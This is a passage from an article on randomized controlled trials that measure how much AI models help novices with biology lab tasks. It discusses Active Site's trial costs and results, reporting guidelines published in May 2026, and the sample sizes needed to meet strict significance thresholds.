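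Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, especially people who can run the operations. Because most of the costs are fixed, letting participants use one more model adds little expense, but measuring that model's own effect is expensive because it requires a separate arm. If Active Site had divided its 77 people between two models, each arm would have had about 38.

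Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because the classifiers that block dangerous requests probably took months to develop. Righetti encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, and so is not a neutral judge of how valuable such trials are. But Righetti also warns against replacing other safety tests with trials, and says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the study.

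A second novice trial is under way or complete. MATS's *Active Site*, a research fellowship notice, mentions a 2026 study that collects chat logs, surveys and weekly notebook entries. If participants record their plans every week, researchers should be able to see when a plan went wrong, as well as what people did in their last attempt.

### What the 33 guidelines would demand

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, include a template for reporting results, in which researchers name the population, model, outcome, comparison and period. For Active Site's trial, they would write roughly that among novices in the Boston area, access to the leading models of mid-2025 lowered the rate of finishing the core tasks by 1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the web alone. A general claim such as "novices lack hands-on skill"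 doesn't fit the template, because it leaves out almost all of these details.

The guidelines' strict significance threshold of 0.005 would be hard for most trials to meet. The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there are no earlier results to go on. These are the approximate numbers of people needed per arm for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

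| Effect size | Usual threshold (0.05) | Strict threshold (0.005) | Difference in effect between two groups (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | 100 | 170 | 670 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 300 | 1,200 |

The median study in the interviews had 110 participants, or about 55 per arm. At the strict threshold, a trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants in total.

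The 4.16-fold result from Zhang and colleagues easily passes the strict threshold. Active Site's best single-task result, the advantage in cell culture among people who attended nearly all the sessions, fails it (p = 0.025). Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A trial with 75 people per arm and Active Site's control-group success rate would have about a 75% chance of detecting that gain at the usual threshold, but only about a 40% chance at the strict one. The Los Alamos pilot could not have passed the strict threshold, because it had only five people in each arm. Even if everyone with the model had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.008.

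The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will find them demanding, but argue that a lighter version would probably not work because the parts depend on one another. Comparing skilled and unskilled users, for instance, is of little use without a large enough sample. They suggest making the guidelines easier to follow instead, with templates, sample-size calculators and training. These would save some planning, but researchers would still have to recruit hundreds of people and supervise them in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose pilot had ten participants, say that such studies can take months to plan and run.
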